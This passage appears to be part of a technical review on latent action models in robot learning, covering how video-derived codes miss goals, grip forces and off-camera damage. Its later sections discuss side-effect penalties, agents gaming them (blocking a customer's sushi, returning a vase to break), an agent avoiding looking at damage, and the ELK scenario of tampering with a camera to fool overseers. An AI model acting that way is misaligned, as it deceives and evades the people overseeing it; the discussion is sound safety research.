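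But the loss doesn't necessarily reward the encoder for using that evidence. The decoder predicts each frame from the earlier frames and the codes so far, and training compares its predictions with the real frames by pixel values, perceptual similarity and optical flow. If a placed cup and a slipped cup look the same in the next frame, a code that tells them apart doesn't improve the prediction of that frame. It might help with a later frame, but the codes for later steps can describe the lunge when it happens.

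Routray and colleagues offer the pickup example as a reason for their design but don't measure it in their main analysis, which compares directions of motion. They found, for instance, that the encoder used different codebook entries for upward and downward movement, and that codes from an upward movement could make an arm move up in another clip. The full system reached 69.8% success on four simulated tasks, against 53.1% for LAPA, but it also differed from LAPA in predicting future frames and sequences of codes. Without future-frame prediction, success fell to 59.4%, so the longer window doesn't account for the whole gain. They also report that their real robot tried again after failed grasps, which is useful behaviour in the finished policy but doesn't show how the encoder would code somebody else's failed grasp.

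Language comes closest to supplying the aim directly. Bu, Yang and colleagues use the same principle as the analysis of skilled actors, that a code needn't contain what the decoder can get elsewhere. They train their codes in two stages. In the first, the encoder and decoder both receive the clip's written instruction. Since the instruction already indicates the task, the codes should mostly record other things, such as camera motion, new objects and people moving in the background. In the second stage, the researchers remove the instruction, freeze the first codebook and add a new one. The new codes have to make up for the missing instruction, so they should describe the task.

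To test this, they trained policies on codes from human video and adapted them to LIBERO. Policies trained on the task-centred codes succeeded in 88.7% of trials on average. The average was 82.3% with codes made in the style of *Genie*, which don't separate the task from other changes, and 56.5% with the first-stage codes. The most relevant comparison is on tasks where the objects and layout stay the same and only the goal varies. On those, policies succeeded in 90.2% of trials with the task-centred codes and 77.2% with the *Genie*-style codes. This is decent evidence that language can steer codes towards what matters for a task.

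These tests are weaker evidence that the codes record aims, because they use successful demonstrations. Suppose a clip is labelled "put the cup on the counter", but the cup slips and falls to the floor. In the first stage, the instruction shifts the decoder's prediction towards a cup on the counter, so the code has to carry the information that the cup fell. In the second stage, the decoder no longer has the instruction, but the real later frame still shows the cup on the floor. A task-centred code for "put on the counter" would make the prediction worse, so the loss again favours a code that describes the fall. The written instruction still states the person's aim, but the encoder that labels new video in this method receives only the frames.

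## Forces that leave little or no visible trace

A hand can press on something without moving it. Suppose the person in the kitchen has shut the drawer and keeps leaning on it. Ignoring sensor noise, two frames from this part of the clip are identical, so *o′* = *o*. If the code is a linear function of the change, *z* = *D*(*o′* − *o*), it is zero whether the person presses with 5 newtons or 50. (One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple.) The code is also zero if a model compresses each frame and subtracts one result from the other, however complicated the compression, because identical frames compress to the same numbers.

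Other encoders may output a nonzero code for two identical frames, and that code may depend on the kitchen. But they still compute it from the frames alone, so it doesn't vary with the force. If the bottleneck adds noise, the code varies randomly, but over the same range at every force.

In the linear case, a hand that rests on the drawer without pressing also gets the zero code, and so does an empty kitchen where nothing happens. Training a policy on such codes does not teach it to press. That is harmless when the drawer is already shut, but some jobs consist mostly of pressing without movement, such as holding a glued joint together while it sets.

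### The same lift at 3 N and at 30 N

Force can also be invisible while something moves. Suppose two fingers hold a rigid cup from opposite sides and lift it slowly. The cup has a mass of 0.3 kg, so gravity pulls it down with 0.3 × 9.81 ≈ 2.94 N, and only friction holds it up. The friction at each finger can be at most the pressing force *n* times the coefficient of friction, which we take to be 0.5. To keep the cup from slipping, the fingers need

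$$2 \times 0.5 \times n \ge 2.94\ \text{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge 2.94\ \text{N}.$$

A grip of 3 N per finger is just enough to hold the cup, and because the cup is rigid, a grip of 30 N brings the fingers no closer together. Both lifts can follow the same path and produce the same frames, in which case every encoder gives them the same code. The difference matters to a robot because 3 N leaves a safety margin of only 2%, while 30 N would crush a paper cup.

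Roboticists describe this with a grasp matrix, which turns the forces at the fingers into the net force and torque on the object. Suppose we look at the cup from the front, with one finger at distance *r* on each side of its centre. The fingers press inwards with $n_1$ and $n_2$, and friction pulls the cup upwards with $t_1$ and $t_2$. Then

$$\begin{bmatrix} F_x \\ F_y \\ \tau \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & -r & r \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} n_1 \\ n_2 \\ t_1 \\ t_2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

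The fingers affect the cup's motion only through the three numbers on the left: the sideways force, the upward force and the torque. If both fingers press 27 N harder, $n_1 - n_2$ stays the same, so the left side does not change. The combinations of finger forces that produce no net force or torque make up the null space of the matrix, and engineers call them internal forces. Here the only one is an equal squeeze from both sides. A hand with more contacts has more internal forces. Five fingertips exert 15 force components, three each, but the net force and torque on an object have only six components, so at least nine independent combinations leave the motion unchanged.

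The cup's motion sets a lower limit on the squeeze. If the cup accelerates upward at 2 metres per second squared without slipping, each finger must be pressing with at least 0.3 × (9.81 + 2) ≈ 3.54 N. If it slips, the fingers are pressing with less force than the lift needs. Someone who knew the cup's weight and the friction could work out this minimum from video, but a steady grip sets no upper limit.

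As with aims, a code can't hold more information about force than the two frames do, no matter how large the code is or how good the decoder is. If half the lifts in a dataset used 3 N, half used 30 N, and the frames were identical, the guess with the lowest squared error would be 16.5 N, which is off by 13.5 N for every lift.

### Visible signs of force

The frames usually hold some information about force, though. A fingertip flattens and turns pale as it presses, a paper cup buckles, and a sponge gets thinner. People also match their grip to what they are holding. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) cites experiments in which people judged an object's weight from its appearance and scaled their first lifting force to match. A frame showing a full saucepan therefore indicates roughly how hard the hand is likely to be gripping.

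People can train software to use these signs. Tristram and colleagues list several such systems, including PressureVision, which estimates the pressure under a hand from a single image, and EgoPHI, which estimates contact forces from head-camera images and the object's shape. Their developers trained these systems on measured pressure or simulated forces. A latent action model gets no such target, and two things make it less likely to record the signs.

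Some forces leave little visible trace because the changes they cause are small. Suppose a soft plastic cup gives by 1 mm for every 10 N. Increasing the force from 3 N to 30 N would move its sides by 2.7 mm. If a frame 256 pixels wide covers half a metre of the kitchen, each pixel covers about 2 mm, so the sides would move little more than one pixel. A latent action code with limited capacity would drop a change this small before it dropped larger ones.

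Steady pressure is also a problem, because the code only needs to describe change. A fingertip that is pale in both frames is already in *o*, and the decoder can copy it from there. A policy could still detect the pale fingertip in its current image, but the loss doesn't require a code that means "press hard". Slipping and breaking cause large visible changes, but only after the wrong force has been applied.

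### How well video features predict force

Tristram and colleagues tested whether models pick up force without training on it. They count 13 models, and their tables list 16 versions. These include image encoders, video encoders, video generators and robot policies. They used two datasets that pair video with measured force:

- In Hoi!, a person operates drawers, doors and cabinets with a handheld gripper that measures the force. One camera films from the person's viewpoint and another from the gripper.
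- In RH20T, people steer a robot through more than 140 tasks. The robot has a force sensor at its wrist, and the researchers used the camera in its hand.

Each model received 64 frames covering 8.5 seconds, which the researchers divided into 32 time steps. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small linear probe to read the force from its internal features. If $h_{t,k}$ is the feature vector for image patch *k* at step *t*, the probe's output is

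$$\hat{u}_t = \max_k \left( w^\top h_{t,k} + b \right).$$

The probe scores every patch with the same weights *w* and offset *b*, and a fixed formula converts the highest score to newtons. This lets the probe pick out the patch where contact happens without anyone marking that patch.

The table shows six of the models, with results for Hoi! from the gripper's camera. "Detects" is the chance that the probe predicts more force for a moment of contact (at least 2 N) than for a moment without contact, so random guessing would score 0.5. "Tracks" is the correlation between predicted and measured force within a stretch of contact. "Explains" is the share of the variance in contact force that the prediction accounts for. It is negative if the prediction is less accurate than always guessing the average contact force.

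| Model | Hoi!: detects | Hoi!: tracks | Hoi!: explains | RH20T: detects | RH20T: tracks | RH20T: explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (single images) | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (video encoder) | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAEv2 (video encoder) | 0.88 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Wan 2.1, 14B (video generator) | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
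| DreamZero (predicts video and actions) | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| π₀ (robot policy) | 0.86 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

Detecting contact is fairly easy, even from single images, but estimating the amount of force is much harder. V-JEPA 2.1 had the best correlations on both datasets, 0.53 and 0.20, and no model explained more than 17% of the variance in contact force. For the strongest tenth of forces on Hoi!, even the best probes were wrong by about 6 N.

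Some of the tracking on Hoi! comes from recognising when contact starts and stops. When Tristram and colleagues included only moments with at least 2 N of force, DINOv3's correlation from the gripper's camera fell from 0.41 to 0.13 and V-JEPA's from 0.53 to 0.27. On RH20T, the correlations hardly changed.

The view from the person's side most closely matches the drawer clip, and the results there were worse. The best correlation was 0.35, and every model was less accurate than always guessing the average contact force. The most accurate camera also varied from one contact to the next. During a push that reached 20.9 N, the V-JEPA probe predicted 18.2 N from the person's viewpoint and 6.4 N from the gripper's, but during another contact the gripper's camera gave the better estimate.

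The models could barely predict weak forces. In 45% of the RH20T contacts, the force never reached 5 N, and no model's correlation on these contacts exceeded 0.04. Above 20 N, V-JEPA and the large Wan model both reached 0.48. In one Hoi! clip, a sustained push peaked at 19.6 N, but no model predicted more than 7 N. This is only one clip, but the result is what we would expect if the models depend on movement, since a long push against something that stays put produces little visible change.

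The RH20T results also don't cover the squeeze on the cup. In *VTAM*, a paper about a robot model with touch, Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out that the opposing forces of two fingertips cancel at a wrist sensor. The sensor registers a gripper pushing on a door, but its reading doesn't change when the gripper squeezes a cup ten times as hard. A squeeze is therefore missing from the force labels in RH20T, and it is also hard to see in the images.

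### What changes the result, and what doesn't

Tristram and colleagues compared four models trained on robot recordings with the models they were built from. In three cases they found no measurable difference in how well the models encode force, even though the recordings show a great deal of manipulation. The fourth, DreamZero, was better than its base, Wan, on Hoi! (0.46 against 0.35) but not on RH20T (0.15 against 0.18). DreamZero and Wan also process video differently, so the gain on Hoi! may not come from robot training.

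The robot policies were the weakest group. Tristram and colleagues suggest that a policy can imitate a demonstrated motion without representing the force behind it, so training never requires it to represent force. The loss of a latent action model doesn't require this either.

V-JEPA learns by predicting missing features, while VideoMAEv2 learns by rebuilding missing pixels. Tristram and colleagues suggest that predicting features makes hidden quantities such as force easier to read. If so, latent action models that predict features might also have an advantage, but the evidence is mixed. After the best possible rescaling of the predictions, V-JEPA explained 19% of the variance on Hoi! (gripper view) and VideoMAEv2 explained 5%, but the gap was smaller on RH20T, at 14% and 12%.

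They also checked whether the probe was too simple. On final-layer features from the person's viewpoint, a nonlinear probe with about 4.3 million parameters raised V-JEPA's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 and its explained variance from −14% to 7%. The other models they tested this way still did worse than a constant guess. In another check, they gave the probe DINOv3's average features for two neighbouring frames and the difference between them. This input, the closest they came to that of a latent action model, lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.32 in the gripper view.

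Training on force labels helped more. The researchers added small trainable layers to V-JEPA and fine-tuned it to predict the forces in RH20T. The correlation on that dataset rose from 0.19 to 0.33, and the share of variance explained rose from 10% to 23%. Some of the missing force information was therefore visible in the video, but ordinary training had not made it readable. The remaining 77% could be invisible, or a better model might find some of it.

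Part of this skill carried over to the Hoi! dataset. With the RH20T probe unchanged, fine-tuning raised the correlation in the gripper view from 0.03 to 0.21. The predicted amounts were still far off, which is unsurprising because the two datasets used different sensors and grippers. Fine-tuning made no difference for the person's viewpoint.

Large multimodal models also did poorly when Tristram and colleagues showed them 16 first-person frames of each contact and asked for the peak force. GPT-6 Astra ranked the contacts best, with a correlation of 0.46, but its estimates were off by 11.2 N on average, compared with 6.7 N for always guessing the median peak from the training data. Claude Fable 5.1 had a smaller average error, 5.7 N, but its estimates barely correlated with the actual forces (0.09). Astra's ranking suggests that general knowledge about objects and effort can help a viewer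 rank forces, even if the viewer can't judge their absolute size.

### From video features to codes

Tristram and colleagues tested features inside video models and policies, not latent action codes, so their results don't measure how much information about force a code contains. A code from a different encoder could in principle hold more than these features do, since the only strict limit is what the frames contain. When a small probe predicts force poorly, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't use, as the nonlinear probe showed for V-JEPA.

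Still, we would be surprised if codes did much better. The models in these tests received 64 frames and kept a long feature vector for every image patch. A latent action model usually compresses one pair of frames into a few dozen numbers or a handful of codebook entries, and training does not reward it for using any of that capacity to encode force. We expect a code to show that a hand has touched the drawer more reliably than how hard the hand is pushing.

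A probe could predict force from latent action codes even if the codes don't record the force applied. On RH20T, a baseline given only the task each recording showed could separate contact from no contact with a score of 0.68, although it was useless for tracking force, with a correlation of 0.02. A code could similarly predict force because heavy doors look different from light ones, but the prediction would fail when someone pushed a familiar door unusually hard.

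### Joint positions and motor commands

Robots record their state and actions as well as video, and researchers can use these recordings in training. *villa-X* (2025) adds a second decoder that predicts the state and actions from the code. This favors codes that record arm movements the camera shows poorly, for example when the gripper is behind an object.

Joint positions alone don't show how hard a gripper squeezes a rigid cup, since the fingers are the same distance apart at 3 N and 30 N. The command can be more informative, because many controllers drive a joint towards a target position and push harder the further the joint is from it. A target 10 mm inside the wall of the cup produces a harder squeeze than a target 1 mm inside, although the fingers stop at the wall in both cases. Training a code to predict the commanded target may therefore lead it to reflect force, as long as the frames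 contain some evidence of that force.

Motor torque is a more direct measure. Tristram and colleagues cite *TA-VLA*, which improved a robot policy's success in tasks with a lot of contact by giving it torque both as an input and as something to predict. They also cite *FD-VLA*, which uses measured force in training so that the finished policy can estimate force from the camera and the robot's state. This can work only to the extent that those inputs contain information about the force. A latent action encoder that receives only frames has even less of that information.

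### Touch sensors and predicted touch

*ACTS* provides the clearest comparison of the effect of force on predicted camera images and on predicted touch. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded 4.9 hours of people handling a rope, a T-shaped block and a computer motherboard with handheld GelSight sensors, which film the inside of a soft gel pad as it deforms against an object. For each object, they trained a world model to predict the next half second of camera and touch images.

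The model's actions are recorded movements of the sensors, not inferred codes. Ma and colleagues add the change in pressing force, Δ*f*, to each movement as if it were extra distance:

$$\Delta \tilde{p} = \Delta p + k\,\Delta f\,\mathbf{n}, \qquad k = 0.5\ \text{mm/N}.$$

Here Δ*p* is the sensor's movement and **n** is the direction straight out of the gel, so pressing 2 N harder counts as moving 1 mm further in. They estimate the force from the touch images, with an average error of about 0.3 N on calibration data.

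They then trained the models again without the force term. For the camera images, PSNR (higher is better) changed by at most 0.3 dB, and no difference was statistically significant. In seven of the nine comparisons, the version with force was very slightly worse. So force seems to add almost nothing to a model's predictions of camera images when the model already receives the sensor's motion as input. A latent action model trained on camera frames would probably gain equally little from recording force, at least over half a second with objects like these.

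Adding force also made little difference to the average scores for touch images. They changed by at most 0.6 dB, and the score for one of the rope sensors was significantly worse. But the difference can be large in individual clips. In one, the right-hand sensor reaches the block. The recorded movement takes it about 22 mm forward over the predicted frames, and the force term adds only 1.2 mm. The model with force draws the block's imprint in the gel, while the model without it draws blank gel. Ma and colleagues explain that the movement doesn't specify where the block's surface is, whereas a rise in force marks the moment of contact.

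The blank prediction still got a slightly higher PSNR in that clip, because a faint, slightly misplaced imprint adds more squared error than no imprint. As with camera images, most of a touch image doesn't change, so squared error gives little weight to the part that matters. In a clip of a sensor lifting off, the model with force scored much higher, 43.8 dB against 37.0. Ma and colleagues chose both clips as illustrations, so we can't tell how often force makes this much difference.

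Two robot actions can look alike on camera and still have different outcomes. *HiTac-WAM* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether predicting touch helps a robot choose between them. The system starts from DreamZero, proposes four short action sequences and predicts a video for each. The videos may all show a well-aligned gripper even though one sequence would miss the object, another would press too lightly and a third would let it slip. The system therefore also predicts contact, how the touch sensor will deform and the risk of slipping for each sequence.

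Xue and colleagues tested the system on grasping potato chips, wiping a blackboard and inserting a USB plug, with 30 trials of each. When the system chose among four actions by how much progress the predicted video showed, it succeeded in 35.6% of trials. When it also considered predicted touch, it succeeded in 61.1%. When it executed a single proposal without choosing, it succeeded in 31.1%. The 95% intervals for the two selection methods don't overlap (26% to 46% and 51% to 71%), but the researchers ran the trials in separate sets and call the comparison descriptive. The difference is good evidence that the predicted videos left out something the robot needed, although the touch predictions drew on recent sensor readings as well as the video.

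Training has to make a model use touch data, not just supply it. Yuan and colleagues' VTAM receives touch and camera images and learns to predict both, along with three numbers that summarise how the gel is deforming: the average shift in each direction and how much the surface is spreading out. They call these numbers a flow-force proxy because they behave somewhat like a force reading but don't require a calibrated sensor.

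| Task | Trials | With the proxy | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a potato chip and move it | 20 | 90% | 10% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 40 | 95% | 10% |
| Place a disk on a peg | 20 | 75% | 55% |

Both versions received the same touch images. Without the proxy, the part of the model that chooses actions attended to touch almost equally whether or not the gripper was in contact. Another policy, π₀.₅, did no better on the chip task when the researchers simply added touch as one more image (5%, compared with 10% without it). These results suggest that the learning target matters as much as the sensor. If a model can reach a low loss without using force, it may ignore force even when the data contain it.

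A single touch reading can be ambiguous too. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *TacWAM* that the same force can belong to a stable grip, growing pressure or an object about to break, so their model also uses recent changes in touch. It learns to reconstruct the force and torque at each side of the gripper separately, so the squeezing forces don't cancel out as they do at the wrist. They report an average success rate of 75.0% on four real tasks, 37.5 percentage points above the best competing method. The method also changes several other things, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the force.

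### Why this doesn't carry over to web video

Ordinary web video has no joint positions, motor torques or touch images. The datasets that do include touch are mostly small. Ma and colleagues used 4.9 hours, and Xue and colleagues used 200 recordings for each task. Larger collections are starting to appear. Yuan and colleagues compare their model with two trained on more than 30,000 hours of robot data, most of it with touch. That approaches the amount of human video used to train DreamDojo, but every hour required a robot with sensors, so this approach loses the main advantage of learning from existing video.

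A latent action model could train on both kinds of data, with touch as an extra target wherever a recording includes it. The encoder might then get better at detecting pale fingertips and bending plastic in web video, much as V-JEPA got better at estimating force after training on labels. But Tristram and colleagues saw no improvement on video from the person's viewpoint, which most head-camera video shows.

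## Side effects outside the frame

When the glass falls behind the cabinet, neither frame of the drawer clip changes. Split the state of the kitchen into a visible part *v*, which is everything that affects the camera's image, and a hidden part *u*, which is everything else. The drawer and the cup belong to *v*, and the glass belongs to *u*. A frame is then *o* = *h*(*v*), where *h* stands for the camera. The push changes the state from (*v*, *u*) to (*v′*, *u′*), and the encoder outputs

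$$z = \psi_{\text{IDM}}\big(h(v),\, h(v')\big).$$

This formula does not include *u* or *u′*, so two pushes that start from the same *v* and end in the same *v′* get the same code, even if only one breaks the glass. As with force, a longer code or true action labels during training would not change this.

Whether a change is visible is separate from whether it is controllable or exogenous. The person's push caused the glass to fall, so the fall is a controllable change, but it happened off camera. A passer-by in view is visible but exogenous. Methods that filter out exogenous change can't recover the glass's fall.

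A code can still correlate with hidden damage. Suppose one push in four is hard, and hard pushes knock the glass down 20% of the time and gentle ones 2%. The glass then falls in 6.5% of all pushes. A code that shows a hard push raises the estimated chance of a fall to 20%, which is a useful warning. But a hard push that knocks the glass down can have exactly the same code as one that doesn't.

### Occlusion and delay

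Objects inside the frame can also be hidden. The hand covers part of the drawer front as it pushes, and a cabinet door can hide a whole shelf. The code doesn't record events in these hidden areas until they change a visible pixel.

An effect can also come too late to appear in the same frame pair as the action. A glass takes about 0.43 seconds to fall from a counter 0.9 metres high. If the frames are a quarter of a second apart, the glass is still in the air in the later frame of the push, so even a camera with a clear view would show the breakage only in the next pair. This is the delay that Schmidt and Jiang warned about. A longer gap between frames would put the push and the breakage in one pair, but no practical gap would cover both someone leaving a fridge door ajar and the food spoiling overnight.

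### Late discovery

Ten seconds after the push, the person looks around the side of the cabinet, and the camera films broken glass on the floor. The earlier frames don't show the pieces, so the decoder can draw them correctly only if the code supplies them. That code records the camera's turn and, if the bottleneck has enough capacity for such a small detail, the appearance of the pieces. It doesn't record the push, which happened about 40 frame pairs earlier.

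The two frames, and so the code, would be the same if a cat had knocked the glass down or if the pieces had been there since the day before. The code marks when the damage came into view, not when or how it happened.

If the camera had filmed the glass intact earlier in the clip, a decoder that sees all the past frames might predict an intact glass. The code would then have to indicate that the glass is broken, but it still wouldn't record what broke it.

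A policy that treats this code as an action would learn that broken glass appears when it turns round. If a user applied the code to another kitchen, a world model might put broken glass on a clean floor. Garrido and colleagues didn't test that, but they did a similar transfer, in which their codes could make a person enter a room in another video. They also note that in navigation video filmed by the moving agent, new content enters the frame at every step and makes clean predictions harder. Late discovery should therefore be common in head-camera footage, although most of what comes into view was there all along and is not damage.

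### The assumption in block-MDP theory

Lee and colleagues analyse latent actions in a framework from Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. It extends the block Markov decision process, or block MDP, a model in which an agent receives observations instead of the underlying state. If *q*(· | *x*) is the distribution of observations in state *x*, and its support is the set of observations that can occur there, the block assumption is

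$$\text{supp}\, q(\cdot \mid x_1) \,\cap\, \text{supp}\, q(\cdot \mid x_2) = \varnothing \quad \text{whenever } x_1 \ne x_2.$$

In a block MDP, no observation can come from two different states, so a single observation identifies the whole state, both the part the agent can influence and the exogenous part. According to *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this condition is the key difference between block MDPs and partially observed problems in general. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, adds that the condition makes memory unnecessary, because past observations add nothing to what the current one reveals.

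The drawer clip violates the assumption because the glass behind the cabinet can be intact or broken, and both states produce the same frame.

We could try to rescue the theory by defining the state as *v* alone, but then the next state would depend on more than the present state and the action. When the person looks round the cabinet, the chance of seeing broken glass depends on how hard they pushed ten seconds earlier, which the present frame doesn't show. The theory fits a fixed camera above an uncluttered table reasonably well, but its guarantees don't cover the hidden consequences of actions filmed by a head camera in a furnished room.

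Even when every consequence is visible, a representation can omit some of them. Efroni and colleagues show that a representation trained only to predict the action between two consecutive observations can merge states that differ in something the agent controls. For example, it may not record whether a vase is broken if that doesn't help predict an arm's last movement.

### What the planner's cost leaves out

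Garrido and colleagues tested whether a model trained on internet video could plan robot movements. Their planner receives a current image and a goal image, which the frozen V-JEPA 2 network turns into representations $s_t$ and $s_g$. For each candidate sequence of real robot actions, the small controller described earlier translates the actions into codes, and the world model predicts the representation *H* steps ahead. The cost of the sequence is

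$$C = \|s_g - \hat{s}_{t+H}\|_2.$$

For the robot arm, *H* is 3, or three-quarters of a second at four frames per second. The planner draws 300 random sequences, keeps the ten with the lowest cost, and draws new sequences near those ten, for 15 rounds in total.

The researchers ran 64 episodes on clips from recorded robot video and scored the plans offline. They summed the planned movements and the robot's actual movements separately, then measured the distance between the two totals.

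| Model | Error, in metres |
|---|---|
| Codes with added noise, high capacity | 0.10 |
| Codes with sparsity, high capacity | 0.13 |
| Codebook, high capacity | 0.14 |
| Codes with added noise, low capacity | 0.49 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, trained on known actions | 0.15 |
| Best earlier model built on V-JEPA 2 | 0.05 |

The best codes had a lower error than one model trained on true actions, but twice the error of the strongest such model. In a navigation test, the same type of code had a relative pose error of 0.40, compared with 0.52 for a navigation policy and 0.35 for a specialised world model. These are good results for a world model trained only on internet video.

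The test measures whether the arm would end up in the right place, and the cost has no term for anything else. If the planner were used to shut the drawer, with a picture of the shut drawer as the goal, a gentle push and a hard push that led to the same predicted representation would have the same cost, even if the hard one broke the glass. If only the hard push could finish within three-quarters of a second, it would have the lower cost and the planner would choose it.

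The planner has some protection against visible side effects. If the goal image shows a cup standing upright, the planner would usually penalize a plan that knocks it over, provided the model predicts the fall. But it compares only the last predicted step with the goal image, so it doesn't penalize a plan in which the cup tips and rights itself before then.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers who work on AI safety have tried to add the missing term. Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed negative side effects among the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared several penalties. Their agents learn by trial and error to maximise a total reward,

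$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s′* is a baseline state, *d* measures how far the real state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Choosing a baseline for the penalty is difficult. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes that other people cause. In one test, an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. One agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt and then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step.

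For the distance *d*, they propose relative reachability, the average loss in the ability to reach other states:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big).$$

In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *y*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *y* and 0 if it can't. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), replaces the target states with a set of reward functions and penalises changes in how much of each reward the agent could still earn.

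The penalty behaves as we want in the kitchen, which has four states because the drawer can be open or shut and the glass whole or broken. If the agent does nothing, all four remain reachable. After a hard push that breaks the glass, only the two states with a broken glass remain reachable, so the penalty is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. After a gentle push, all four are still reachable, so the penalty is zero.

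The same penalty is zero for both pushes when it is computed from images that show only the drawer. These images distinguish only two states, open and shut, and both are reachable after either push. Attainable utility has the same problem if the agent estimates its values from these images, since identical images give identical values.

An image-based penalty could even discourage the agent from looking at damage. Before the camera turns toward the broken glass, a model may treat a view of the glass intact as reachable. Once the camera has recorded the pieces, that view no longer counts as reachable, so a penalty that compares turning with not turning attributes the damage to the turn. The agent could avoid this penalty by never looking behind the cabinet. We infer this from the formula. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test it, because their agents observe the full state of small grid worlds.

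Both measures can handle delayed effects if the agent has a good model of the world. Krakovna and colleagues run the model forward with the agent doing nothing, so a vase placed on a conveyor belt breaks a few steps later and counts against the step that put it there. In their tests, both measures avoided the bad behaviours described above when combined with the one-step baseline. Those tests used a perfect model of the environment, whereas a learned video model would have to predict the fall of a glass it can't see.

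### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault from theft. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence they rated highly. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others produce an equally good video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

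The obvious fix is to install more cameras and other sensors, perhaps with cameras watching one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all the sensors. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors against the very system that is supposed to guard the diamond. For an ordinary household robot, the case for adding sensors is stronger than they allow. The glass falls behind the cabinet by accident, so one more camera in the right place would solve that particular problem.

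"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using the prediction model itself to find out what the camera doesn't show. It argues that a model that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must in some sense "know" about the tampering, and that a second network, the reporter, could learn to answer questions about it. People would train the reporter on cases they understand. But two reporters could do equally well in training: one that reports the information in the model, and one that reports what a person would conclude from the video.

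The drawer clip is harder in one respect, because predicting its frames doesn't require any information about the glass, so the model may not encode any. Training on longer videos would only weakly encourage a latent action model to keep track of the glass. A model that had to predict what the person sees ten seconds later from earlier frames alone would benefit from doing so. But a latent action model's encoder receives the later frame during training and can pass information about the pieces to the decoder when they appear, so the decoder can predict them correctly without having tracked the glass.

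### Do video models track events they can't see?

In 2026, two benchmarks tested whether general video generators continue an event after it leaves the view. Neither tested latent action codes, and both are easier than the drawer clip because the object is visible at the start and a text prompt describes the event.

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) sets 225 tasks, such as pouring water or burning a match. Partway through, something blocks the view, the lights go off or the camera turns away, and then the view returns. A vision-language model judges whether the process has progressed, whether the physics is plausible and whether the scene is still coherent. A task counts as a success only if all three hold.

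Every model succeeded in fewer than 10% of the tasks. Veo 3 reached 8.7% and Sora 2 Pro 8.1%, while all four camera-controlled models, including Genie 3, scored zero. Averaged over Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process continued in 84.6% of videos with a clear view and 17.4% of those with an interrupted view. (The main results imply a slightly lower average for interrupted views, about 15%.) These two models could evidently depict the processes, but usually stopped them when the view was interrupted.

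Camera-controlled models tended to freeze the scene while the camera turned. When they did keep an event going, they often ignored the instruction to turn. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari suspect that the cause is the training data, which includes many computer-generated tours of static scenes. If so, better data could fix part of the problem.

In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated 9,600 videos with 23 models. In one example, a cat is about to jump onto a bed, the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. They found that models tend to show the object as it was when the camera turned away. Objects that should have moved came back correctly more often than objects that should have changed in place, for instance by tipping over. Gen3C, a model that stores a 3D record of the scene, scored 0.71 and 0.56 respectively,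 where 1 is best.

However, their scores don't isolate the effect of losing sight of the object. Gen3C scored 0.64 for the state of returned objects and 0.56 for objects in view, but the first score covers only the 73% of videos in which the object left and came back clearly enough to judge. The comparison by Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari is better evidence that the interruption itself causes the errors.

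*World Observer* (2026) criticises both benchmarks for relying on vision-language models, which can judge whether a returning object looks natural but can't verify where it went. This criticism is fair for precise claims about position, but it matters less for judging whether a match has burned down. In the first benchmark, the automatic judge agreed with people on this about as often (80%) as people agreed with one another (75%).

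### Memory, more cameras and sound

A model with memory can keep track of a cup while a hand covers it, but it also needs a model of how things change to work out what has happened to the cup. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari found that VMem, which has a memory module, recalled the first view quite accurately but failed to advance the event. Lu and colleagues make the same point about Gen3C, whose stored record can't contain changes the model never observed. Memory also can't help with a glass that never appeared in the video.

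More cameras turn part of *u* into *v*. *World Observer* uses panoramic video, which still shows what an ordinary camera has turned away from. That would help with the cat on the bed, but not with the glass if the cabinet blocks the panoramic camera's view of it. A camera behind the cabinet would help only if training also required the model to predict that camera's view.

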